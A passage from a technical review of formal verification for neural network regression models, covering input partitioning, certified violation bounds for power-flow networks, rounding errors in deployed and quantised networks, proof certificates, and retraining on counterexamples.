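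The requirement actually holds for 73% of the range. Each remaining cell contains at least one violation, but many also contain safe inputs.

A uniform grid does unnecessary work, because checking the first four cells already proves the whole upper half safe. Adaptive methods split only the cells that fail. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a verifier that cuts a failed box to isolate the counterexample in one piece, leaving the other pieces for further checks. Cells that straddle a sloping boundary never become entirely safe, so the program also needs a stopping rule, such as the minimum cell width used in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021).

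*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) applies a uniform grid to a regression network that estimates a camera's position from an image of a road. The grid splits the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle, the only two quantities that vary in the simulated scene, because splitting the image's 1,024 pixels would be infeasible. The search over fuel states in the aircraft gauge study uses the same idea.

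For each cell, they calculated an interval for every pixel and used a MILP solver to find the lowest and highest estimates. If the true value in a cell lies between l and u, and the network's estimate between l′ and u′, the error is at most

max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The study divided the operating range into 960,000 cells and solved four MILPs for each, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The error in the offset was at most 15.8% of the measurement range, but at most 3.3% in 99% of the cells, which a single bound for the whole operating range would not have shown. Sampling found an actual error of 11.4%, so the worst-case error is between 11.4% and 15.8%.

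Part of the remaining gap comes from the method. Even a perfect network gets an error bound as wide as the cell, because the formula compares the lowest true value with the highest estimate. Smaller cells reduce this slack and tighten the pixel intervals. They also require more queries, but very large cells were slow too, because more neurons became unstable. The total time was lowest at a width of 0.2 among the five sizes Yang and Rinard tried.

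Adding a third quantity, such as the camera's height, and splitting it into 1,000 intervals would require 960 million cells and about 20 months on the same processors. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth with the number of inputs, so *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) favors it for high-dimensional problems.

A network can still be used when some cells remain unproved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of aircraft collision avoidance in which a network replaced most of a large lookup table. The network's developers divided part of the operating range into 304,000 cells and tried to prove that the network's advice matched the table in each one. They kept the table's entries for every cell where the proof failed, and the system used those entries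 for inputs in those cells.

Christensen and colleagues use a finer grid but check only its points, 53,792 for each network in the horizontal version. This guarantees correct advice at those points but not between them.

### One query for the whole range

Giraud and colleagues run the verifier on the whole operating range at once and leave any splitting to it, rather than dividing the range into cells beforehand. Their networks solve AC optimal power flow, the version of the generator-setting problem with the full nonlinear grid equations. The grids have 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, and every load can vary independently between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

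The study compares two designs. The "power" network predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional solver then works out the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give all the other quantities. The first design always balances supply and demand, but a verifier cannot propagate bounds through the solver, so the certificates cover only generator power and generator voltages. With the second design, a verifier can also bound reactive power (the part of AC power that flows back and forth without doing useful work), line flows and the voltages at all buses.

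For each grid, Giraud and colleagues trained both designs twice, with and without a penalty on the guaranteed worst case. Every version learned from 40,000 solved examples and paid a penalty for breaking limits at those examples. The second version added the term

Λ × (sum, over types of limit, of the average guaranteed worst violation),

where Λ sets the weight of the penalty. CROWN computes each worst violation for the whole range, so the training also discourages violations at inputs that no example contains. An earlier study of the DC problem penalised generator violations only at examples. As *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* reports, that was enough to cut the exact worst case by at least 25%.

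In the voltage network, power is a product of voltage and current, which CROWN has to enclose between flat surfaces. If the two factors lie in intervals of widths a and b, the surfaces can be off by as much as ab/4. Halving both intervals therefore cuts the slack to a quarter. This explains the order of the training:

- For the first 50 passes through the data, the network learns without the new penalty.
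- From pass 50, the penalty covers voltages and line currents.
- After pass 300, it also covers the generators' power, whose bounds are tighter because the voltage and current intervals have already shrunk.

Halfway through the 1,000 passes, the program also sets half of the weights to zero, which makes the finished network easier to verify.

### What the certificates show

After training, Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN in a binary search to find a guaranteed limit on each violation. The table compares these limits with the largest violation among 5,000 test patterns. It covers active power, the part of AC power that does useful work, in multiples of a base value, usually 100 MW.

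| Grid and design | Test maximum, standard | Certified limit, standard | Test maximum, penalised | Certified limit, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57, power | 0.00 | 2.37 | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| 57, voltage | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118, power | 0.00 | 6.06 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| 118, voltage | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300, power | 0.00 | 29.73 | 0.00 | 16.50 |
| 300, voltage | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
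| 793, power | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| 793, voltage | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating limits of the voltage networks as verified, meaning that they have a guaranteed upper bound on each violation. This bound may be well above zero. A bound of 4.66 means that no allowed demand pattern pushes a generator more than about 466 MW past its limits, but generators could still exceed them.

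Some certificates did reach zero, showing that the penalised voltage network for the 57-bus grid never overloads a line and that the penalised power network for the 118-bus grid never breaks a generator's voltage limits. The next table gives the certified limits for the voltage networks' other quantities, before and after adding the penalty. A voltage violation of 1 equals the normal voltage.

| Grid | Line flow | Bus voltage | Reactive power |
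|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 63.06 → 3.90 |
| 118 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 69.34 → 2.53 |
| 300 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 314.31 → 9.22 |
| 793 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 3,559 → 6.72 |

The very large improvements are in the certified limits. On the 793-bus grid, the certified limit on active power fell by a factor of 820, while the test maximum hardly changed. The true worst case was between 0.75 and 3,820 without the penalty and is between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. It may have fallen a great deal or not at all, because the penalty, like the robust training of the fuel sensor, also tightens the bounds themselves. A strong gradient attack on the standard network would help show whether the true worst case fell.

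Real violations could also be large, because some lines in these grids have so little resistance to changes in current that a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50.

For the power networks, the penalty cut the certified limit on active power by 44% to 89%. Giraud and colleagues report a smallest reduction of 55%, but that is roughly the share that remained. Their line flows have no certified limit, and they got worse in testing on the 300-bus grid, where the largest overload rose from 1.20 to 1.77.

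The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly by most measures. On the 300-bus grid, the voltage network's cost score, where 100% would match the conventional solver, fell from 97.8% to 95.8%, the lowest in the study. But on the 793-bus grid, the match between predicted and actual active demand at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and for reactive demand from 81.7% to 72.0%. The certificates do not limit this mismatch, so a voltage network could satisfy every certified limit and still fail to deliver the right power to individual loads.

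Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours with the penalty and 20 without. For the power networks, the penalty added almost nothing.

Giraud and colleagues argue that the remaining generator violations matter less, because an operator can clamp each setting to its limit. Clamping keeps the generator safe, but another generator then has to make up the difference. Voltages and line flows cannot be clamped this way, and a possible voltage violation of 0.35 is far too large for a grid that normally keeps voltages within several per cent of nominal.

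The penalty also weights all generators equally, because it averages their violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the certified generator violations were below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, while the worst was 10.83%. An engineer might prefer to penalise the largest violation directly.

### A wide range or a tight bound

Narrowing the range lowers the certified limits. For the penalised networks, Giraud and colleagues cut an equal amount, δ, of up to 20 percentage points from each end of every load's range. At δ = 20 points, only one demand pattern is left, with every load at 80%.

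For the power networks, nearly all the certified violations fell close to zero as the range shrank. The largest remainder was 5% of the original value, for active power on the 300-bus grid. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even in extremely small ranges. Giraud and colleagues attribute these to loose bounds on the nonlinear formulas and to searches that ran out of time. Some of these violations may be real, since the team's test patterns produced violations of up to 3.70.

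A modest cut to each load's range can remove almost all of the operating range's volume. In the DC study, cutting 8 percentage points from each end sharply lowered the worst cases. On a grid with 42 loads, the same cut leaves 60% of each load's range but only 0.6^42 of the volume, or about 5 × 10^−10. By a rough calculation with the correlated loads that Giraud and colleagues use, about a fifth of realistic demand patterns would still fall inside the reduced range.

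A narrow guarantee is useful only if the system can handle the remaining inputs some other way. It is easy to check whether a demand pattern lies in a box, and a conventional optimiser can take over when it does not. But if the optimiser has to solve four patterns out of five, the system runs at most about 1.25 times as fast as the optimiser alone. Training on a wider range than the network will be used on, as Venzke and colleagues suggest, is more promising because it keeps the useful range intact. In their camera example, Yang and Rinard trained the network on offsets and angles beyond those they verified.

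### Whether the extreme inputs can occur

A certified limit for the whole range has to cover even its most unusual corners, such as a pattern with one load at 60% and its neighbour at 100%. The box allows this gap of 40 percentage points, but in the distribution that Giraud and colleagues sample, the standard deviation of the gap between two loads is about 6 points. Most of the corners are therefore absent from the training data, and part of the certified violation may come from demand patterns that will never occur on the grid.

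A verifier can exclude such patterns if engineers can describe them. Venzke and colleagues' formulation accepts any linear constraints on the loads, including limits on the total demand or on the difference between two loads. For example, the two-neuron network's lowest output over its whole operating range is −1.0, at (0.9, 0). If the two inputs never differ by more than 0.05, the lowest output rises to 0.7, so the requirement of 0.65 holds for all remaining inputs.

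As with the two thermometers, such a proof does not cover cases where the correlation fails, such as when a factory shuts down and one load drops sharply while the rest of the region's loads stay normal. A grid engineer can look at the demand pattern in a counterexample and judge whether it could happen, but has no pattern to inspect when no counterexample reaches the certified limit.

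## What a proof says about the software that runs

The certified limits on the power-grid networks, like most of the other proofs discussed so far, apply to the networks as formulas in exact real-number arithmetic. The program that runs on a controller or server rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. A property that holds for the formula can therefore fail for the program.

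### Rounding and the order of additions

Most networks run in single precision, a floating-point format that stores a number as 24 significant binary digits and a power of two. After each addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest number the format can hold. Rounding normally changes the result by at most one part in 2^24, or about six parts in a hundred million.

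Rounding depends on the intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the sum. Tsao and Talbot give the example of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software libraries and graphics processors order their additions differently, so the same network file can produce different outputs on different machines.

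Rounding can also break a property that is obvious from the formula. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

These errors are usually tiny. For a sum of n terms added one after another, *TAO* (2025) derives the standard limit

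|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is 2^−24 in single precision. For 216 terms, the number of loads in the Airbus surrogate, γ is about 0.000013. Next to a tolerance of 5%, that is negligible unless large terms nearly cancel.

Cancellation can make the error much larger. Suppose a program computes the two-neuron network's output as

y = 1 + 3 h1 − 2 (h2 + 1,000,000) + 2,000,000.

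In exact arithmetic, the extra numbers cancel without changing the output, but in single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart. At (0.525, 0.4), where h1 = 0.025 and h2 = 0.225, the bracket rounds to 1,000,000.25. If the program cancels the large numbers first, it returns 1 + 0.075 − 0.5 = 0.575, which is below both the exact output of 0.625 and the exact minimum over the whole square, 0.6. Adding from left to right happens to give 0.625, because a second rounding error offsets the first.

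### Guarantees that fail for the deployed network

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this trick on classifiers to target a certifier that has a formally verified implementation and does its own calculations in exact fractions. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of those images, a search found another image within the certified distance that the running program labelled differently.

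On three ordinary classifiers, the same search found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. Counterexamples existed only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore a small risk for a normally trained single-precision network, but a serious one if someone can tamper with the weights.

The risk extends beyond one certifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed in 2020 how to find inputs that expose false claims by two verifiers. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, cite a more general argument by Szász and colleagues (2025) that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed one. Even if a bound-propagation tool accounts correctly for its own rounding, its bounds enclose the value the network would have in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the value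 the program returns. Szász and colleagues tested well-known verifiers on networks built to react to the order and precision of the program's operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

The experiments concern classifiers, but the argument also applies to regression. Rounding breaks a proved property only if the gap between the worst-case output and the limit is smaller than the rounding error. An engineer can see the size of that gap from the worst-case value, but not from a result of "proved" alone, which is the same whether the worst case uses half of the tolerance or all of it.

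### Fixed-point and quantised networks

Rounding errors are much larger on small controllers, many of which have processors that handle only whole numbers. A fixed-point program stores each value as a whole number of steps of size 2^−F, where F is the number of bits after the binary point. In *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) identify two sources of error, rounding to the nearest step and overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the format. A quantised network also stores its weights, inputs and hidden values as whole numbers.

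Suppose a controller runs the two-neuron network with F = 8, so that one step is 1/256, and the output must not fall below 0.595. The exact minimum is 0.6, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic correctly reports the property proved. At that worst input, (0.5, 0.4), the program stores 0.5 as 128 steps and 0.4 as 102. It stores the constants 0.9 and 0.1 as 230 and 26. It then computes

h1 = max(0, 128 + 102 − 230) = 0

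h2 = max(0, 128 − 102 + 26) = 52

y = 256 + 3 × 0 − 2 × 52 = 152 steps, or 0.594,

which breaks the limit.

Each input between 0.4 and 0.6 rounds to one of 53 values, so the program can receive only 2,809 different pairs. Running all of them shows that this is the only pair that fails. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would miss it about 70% of the time.

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposes this kind of exhaustive check for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The method puts a rounding step in front of the network to make the number of possible inputs finite, then runs every rounded input on the target implementation. The result is exact for that implementation, whatever rounding its arithmetic does. The method suits controllers with few inputs but is infeasible for the heat-exchanger surrogates, which have 102 inputs.

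For larger networks, an engineer can bound the gap between the original network f and its quantised version f_Q:

max |f(x) − f_Q(x)| over all x in the box.

*Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) computes an upper limit on the gap between the original and quantised networks' outputs, and *QEBVerif* (2022) checks whether that gap stays within a stated bound. Both suit regression well because they deal with differences in output values. If the original network's true error is at most 0.24 and the gap is at most 0.03, the quantised network's true error is at most 0.27.

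A verifier can also encode the whole-number arithmetic itself. Mistry, Saha and Biswas do this in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, using a mixed-integer program that reproduces the quantised calculation bit for bit. Sena and colleagues instead gave the network's code to ESBMC, a program that searches for errors in software. ESBMC found violations in about 86% of 21 test cases on an image-recognition network, but the median run took around 46 hours.

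### Verifying the program itself

Manino and colleagues tested whether general software verifiers can handle ordinary floating-point neural network code. These tools read a C program and follow its arithmetic exactly, including the rounding. Their benchmark contains 912 programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half the programs satisfy their specification and the rest violate it, and the researchers established in advance which was true for most of them.

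For the regression part of the benchmark, Manino and colleagues trained 16 networks on 100 sample points to approximate a fourth-degree polynomial of one input. Single precision has a finite number of values between −2 and 3, so they could run each network on all of them and find the input with the largest error. They then took an interval of width 0.1 around that input and asked whether the output stayed within a given distance of a straight-line approximation to the polynomial. They used six distances per network, three too small for this to hold and three large enough, which gave 96 problems with known answers.

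Each of the eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. In the table, a false alarm is a violation reported in a correct program, and a false proof is a report that a program with a violation is correct.

| Verifier | Correct, of 912 | False alarms | False proofs | Correct on the polynomial networks, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 45 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
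| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most attempts ended without a verdict. The tools did best on single layers, and ESBMC solved only the six simplest polynomial problems. None of the eight tools settled any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities for moving systems such as aircraft, although those networks have only two or three layers of 32 to 64 neurons. Exact reasoning about the code is therefore not yet a practical substitute for verifying the real-number network.

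Many of the false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, which the tools did not model properly. When Manino and colleagues supplied C code for these functions, nearly all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected problems disappeared.

Earlier versions of ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, had a worse record. A fault in one of its algorithms led to many false proofs in 2022 and 2023, and nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark came out. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

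### Replaying a counterexample and trusting a proof

An engineer can easily expose a false alarm if the verifier supplies the input. The engineer runs the deployed program on that input, with the compiler settings and hardware used in service, and checks the output against the limit. For a drift limit, the engineer also runs the program at the operating point and compares the two outputs. VNN-COMP's organisers apply a similar check in a fixed software environment.

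Manino and colleagues converted competition networks to C and replayed the known counterexamples for 208 violated properties. The C code reproduced a violation for 206 of these properties. For the other two, none of the 11 counterexamples caused a violation. A failed replay shows only that the code satisfies the property at that input, so another input nearby may still violate it.

A false proof provides no input to test on the model. Tsao and Talbot gave several tools nine problems with a five-minute limit, switching off the tools' preliminary attacks to test the solvers alone. α,β-CROWN declared two of the problems proved even though other tools found counterexamples to both. PyRAT, running on a graphics processor, also gave two wrong verdicts. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had used attacks and a MILP solver as well, and answered every problem in the full set correctly. Attacks can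 therefore hide faults in the proof procedure by finding counterexamples before it starts.

These problems are unusually sensitive to rounding. The networks encode logic puzzles, and in the version Manino and colleagues describe, a violation requires the outputs to reach exact values. An engineering tolerance usually leaves more room for rounding error, but if a verifier's lower bound on the output is only 0.0000001 above the limit, its own rounding errors could account for the difference.

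### Rounding outward and leaving a margin

A verifier can keep its own calculations sound with directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact value stays between them. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, but switching the rounding direction so often is slow. In Tsao and Talbot's test, that version settled one of the nine problems in the time allowed. PyRAT's graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that offers no control over rounding. Tsao and Talbot built a solver called JET that rounds soundly on both kinds of hardware. It gave no wrong answers but settled only two problems.

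Directed rounding in a verifier does not automatically account for rounding errors in the deployed program. For example, a verifier that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 by canceling the large numbers first gets exactly 1, with no rounding error to enclose. A single-precision program that computes the same sum from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 100,000,001.

Covering the program requires a limit E on how far its output can be from the exact network's output anywhere in the box. The engineer then tightens the requirement by that amount:

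- To guarantee that the program's output stays above a fixed limit, prove that the exact output stays above the limit plus E.
- To guarantee a drift tolerance T, prove that the exact drift is at most T − 2E, because rounding can affect both outputs.

In the fixed-point controller, each input is off by at most 1/512 and each of the two constants by about 0.0016. Each hidden neuron can therefore be off by about 0.0055, and y by at most five times that, or 0.027. Since the exact minimum of y is 0.6, the program's output can't fall below 0.572. Its actual minimum is 0.594, so the 0.027 margin is safe but more than four times as large as this case needs.

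Murray computes E for single-precision networks layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds its own, and the method also checks that no value can overflow. The share of certified test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit classifier, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for a classifier of small colour photographs. Also running the photograph classifier in double precision and measuring the actual differences raised its share to 32.95%. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method certified no images.

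For regression, the error limit matters more than these percentages. A margin of a few millionths is negligible for a surrogate with a tolerance of several per cent, but rounding may take up a large part of a quantised controller's tolerance.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature one correct as nearly infeasible. A more practical approach is to have a much simpler program check each proof, using a certificate of the kind Marabou produces.

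The earlier proof that y ≥ 0.6 in the two-neuron network, which split on the second neuron, makes a very short certificate. For the case where that neuron is on, it needs only the multipliers 2, 1 and 4:

2 × (h1 ≥ z1), 1 × (h1 ≥ 0) and 4 × (x2 ≥ 0.4).

The checker only has to add up these inequalities and confirm that they imply the bound. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

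Certificates for real networks can be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived but that are unnecessary for the proof. Their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verifier's run time.

The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Using exact fractions instead avoids rounding errors. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one certificate this way grows only in proportion to the size of the numbers and constraints.

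Developers can also prove part of a verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* shows that the component that divides the input region is correct and always finishes. The proof does not cover the routines that test each piece, which are interchangeable.

None of this closes the gap between the formula and the program. The certificate above is valid, and the fixed-point controller still returns 0.594.

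TorchLean tries to connect proofs about a network to the software that runs. It is built in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. George and colleagues define a network once and interpret that definition in exact real numbers, in intervals or in a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. They have proved that, for basic operations without overflow, the bit-level model gives the exact result rounded to single precision. Outside solvers can produce candidate bounds, which Lean checks against the network's definition.

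One stage of refining a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python but 1,212 seconds in the bit-level model. On 30 digit-classification problems, the bounds that Lean checked proved 6 properties, while an outside solver reported 13. Even Lean's checks used the computer's fast floating-point arithmetic, which Lean cannot reason about and which TorchLean lists as an assumption.

The proof also does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors. George and colleagues specify what each operation should compute and assume that the code matches this specification. They test this assumption but do not prove it.

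## How the findings enter retraining and safety assessment

If a counterexample still breaks the limit when an engineer replays it on the deployed program, it is a real violation of the specification. The fault may be in the network, the specification or the training data, and each calls for a different repair.

### Finding the fault

The engineer first checks whether the input could occur. On a 9-bus grid with a wind farm, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used a solver to find the highest wind output at which a neural network would still label the grid safe. For two versions of the network, the answers were 97.4% and 99.1% of the wind farm's capacity, both above the true limit of 92.5%. But the solver had set the load and the other generators to zero, so the one remaining generator would have had to absorb all the wind power. Once they required that generator to stay within its limits, the answers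 fell to 90.3% and 89.0%, so the networks were slightly too cautious for states that could occur.

The next step is to compare the output with the correct answer at the same input. Suppose again that the two-neuron network approximates the law g = 4 x2² + 0.1. At the counterexample (0.5, 0.4), the network returns 0.6 and the law gives 0.74. The law never falls below 0.74 in the square, so a correct network would meet the requirement of 0.65, and the violation is due to an error in this network.

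With a drift tolerance of 0.4, the specification has to change. The search finds (0.6, 0.6), where the network's output rises by 0.6, but the law itself rises by 0.44 there, so even an exact network would fail. Whether the network's error of 0.16 at that input is acceptable must be decided separately.

If the network is at fault, the training examples near the counterexample may explain why. If their recorded values are wrong, the network has learned the mistake, and the data need correcting. If there are no examples nearby, new ones should help. If there are already many correct examples nearby, adding more will probably help little, and the network may be too small or poorly trained.

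The direction of the error affects how urgent the repair is. On a 14-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found a safe state that their network labelled unsafe after each input moved by 0.5% of its range. That mistake causes a false alarm, whereas the opposite mistake would hide a dangerous state from the operator.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

When the network is at fault, the usual response is to add the counterexamples to its training data. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this on the 9-bus grid in a loop:

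1. Search around every training example, with boxes of several sizes, for a perturbed input that changes the network's label.
2. Compute the correct label at that input with a conventional grid calculation, and keep the input only if the network is wrong.
3. Add these inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain.
4. Repeat the search around the test examples to measure the effect.

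The test examples never supply training data, because the network could then do well on them without improving elsewhere.

One round added 1,152 counterexamples to 8,500 training examples. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The network classified some test points correctly even though they had a genuine counterexample nearby. The share of all test points in this group fell from 1.3% to 0.7% for perturbations of 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% for perturbations of 10%.

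These networks are classifiers, but the loop can be applied to regression by replacing the correct label with the correct output. The search's contribution to the gain is less clear, because Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did not compare their result with a network trained on 1,152 extra points chosen at random. Sun made a similar comparison for a fluid surrogate, and random perturbations worked better on familiar inputs.

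Correcting the output at one input can also make the network less accurate at others. Changing the two-neuron network's weight on h2 from −2 to −1.3 gives the correct output of 0.74 at (0.5, 0.4). It also raises the lowest output in the square to 0.74, so the network now meets the requirement. But the output at the operating point moves from the correct 1.10 to 1.17, and the largest true error in the square rises from 0.24 to 0.25. After any retraining, an engineer therefore has to repeat the searches that the old network passed.

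Training on guaranteed bounds, as in the fuel-sensor and power-grid studies, does not rely on individual counterexamples, but the finished network still needs verifying.

### Keeping proofs through an update

Retraining also invalidates every proof about the old network, since a proof applies to one set of weights. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) describes a way to carry proofs over to the retrained network. "Regression" in the title appears to have its software meaning, the loss of behaviour that used to work, and Pham and Sun tested only classifiers.

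Their method stores a certificate for each proved property, which gives a guaranteed interval for every neuron. It uses the certificates in three ways:

- Before retraining, it samples a few inputs from each proved region, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the new training data as reminders.
- During retraining, it penalises neurons that leave their certified intervals.
- After each pass through the data, it checks the certificates. If one has failed and the verifier cannot prove the property again, it adjusts the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

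The two-neuron network illustrates the adjustment. Interval arithmetic puts y between 0.40 and 1.90, which proves that y stays above 0.25. Suppose retraining changes the weight on h2 to −2.6, so the weighted sum 3 h1 − 2.6 h2 lies between −0.78 and 0.90. To keep y in its old interval, the added constant would have to be at least 1.18 and at most 1.00, which is impossible. But the property only requires y to be at least 0.25, so the method can widen the interval, and any constant of at least 1.03 restores the proof.

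Pham and Sun compared the full method with ordinary retraining and with the reminders alone.

| Task | Properties proved before | Kept, ordinary | Kept, reminders only | Kept, full method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Small colour photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
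| Income from census data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The full method kept every property, mostly because of the reminders. Only the collision avoidance network needed its constants adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. Training took slightly longer, for example 84 seconds instead of 77 for collision avoidance.

Retraining can preserve a network's proofs while reducing its accuracy on inputs they do not cover. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. After four rounds of retraining, all 25 of its original proofs, which concerned images of 0 and 1, still held. But its accuracy over all ten digits was 34.2%, and it recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7. Keeping a fifth of the old training data raised the accuracy to 89.5% and also preserved the proofs. An engineer who updates a virtual sensor should likewise keep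 old recordings from the whole operating range, not just proofs around a few operating points.

Two parts of the method would need care in regression. Reminders labelled by the old network would pass its errors on to the new one, so the values should come from a simulator if there is one. Adjusting a constant is also riskier than in classification. In the two-neuron example, it adds 0.03 to every output, which would seldom change a classifier's label but directly affects a regression network's error.

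### Restricting the network or backing it up

An engineer can also leave the network unchanged and restrict its use. The two-neuron network meets its requirement if neither input moves by more than 0.0875, so sensors accurate to within that amount would be enough. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest using a network only where its results are provably correct.

A restriction of this kind needs a monitor to enforce it. Besides checking the inputs, the monitor can check the output and switch to a conventional calculation whenever y falls below 0.65. The output check would catch every violation of that limit, but it would miss the larger error at (0.4, 0.6), where the network returns a plausible 1.3 instead of the correct 1.54.

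*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a more elaborate design for aircraft collision avoidance, demonstrated by the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace. A neural network and a conventional backup program each plan an escape route. A separate program predicts where both aircraft will fly, assesses the plans and selects one. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network.

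With this design, the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can assess with established methods. The backup must take over in time and work in the conditions that cause the network to fail. Switching to the backup doesn't help if it relies on the same broken sensor as the network.

### Figures for an assessment

Safety assessments most commonly summarize the searches by the share of operating points that pass. Suppose a verifier proves that 600 of 1,000 points pass, finds violations at 10 and runs out of time on the other 390. Leaving out the undecided points gives a pass rate of 98.4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 99%. The undecided points are not a random sample, since solvers tend to take longest when the worst case is close to the allowed limit. An assessment should therefore report the shares proved, violated and undecided, along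 with the time limit.

The definition of a violation affects whether retraining appears to help. After Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained their network for the 9-bus system, the share of points whose predicted label could change was almost the same as before for perturbations above 1%. Many of those changes were correct, because the perturbation had moved the grid from safe to unsafe. The improvement appeared only when the predictions were compared with the correct labels. Similarly, measuring only how much a regression network's output changes could hide an improvement.

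A pass rate also depends on which operating points are in the sample. The 14-bus network classified 99.8% of its 1,500 test points correctly, but only 15 of those points were safe, so labelling every point unsafe would have scored 99.0%. The network misclassified three of the 15 safe points. For a virtual sensor, separate pass rates for start-up, idling and full load would make failures in a rare condition visible even when most of the sample comes from a common one.

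Worst-case deviation is more informative than a pass rate if the assessment states whether the figure came from an attack, which can understate the deviation, or from a bound, which can overstate it. An average over many operating points can hide a much larger deviation at one of them.

The smallest violating perturbation can be misleading when it is physically impossible. On a 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis measured how far the generators had to move from zero output before the neural network classified the grid as safe. The distance was 59.4% of the generators' range when the search did not require supply to match demand, and 65.2% when it did. The correct distance was 66.2%. A perturbation's measured size also depends on the units of each input, so it is best to measure the change in each input in multiples of its sensor noise.

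The margin to a physical limit is the figure most directly related to safety, and it is easy to overstate. Suppose a surrogate never predicts a stress above 90 in the input box, and the part can withstand 100. The predicted margin is 10, but if the surrogate can be wrong by 15, the real stress could reach 105. The engineer has to subtract the surrogate's largest true error from the margin, along with any error in the reference simulation and any rounding error in the deployed program.

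### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

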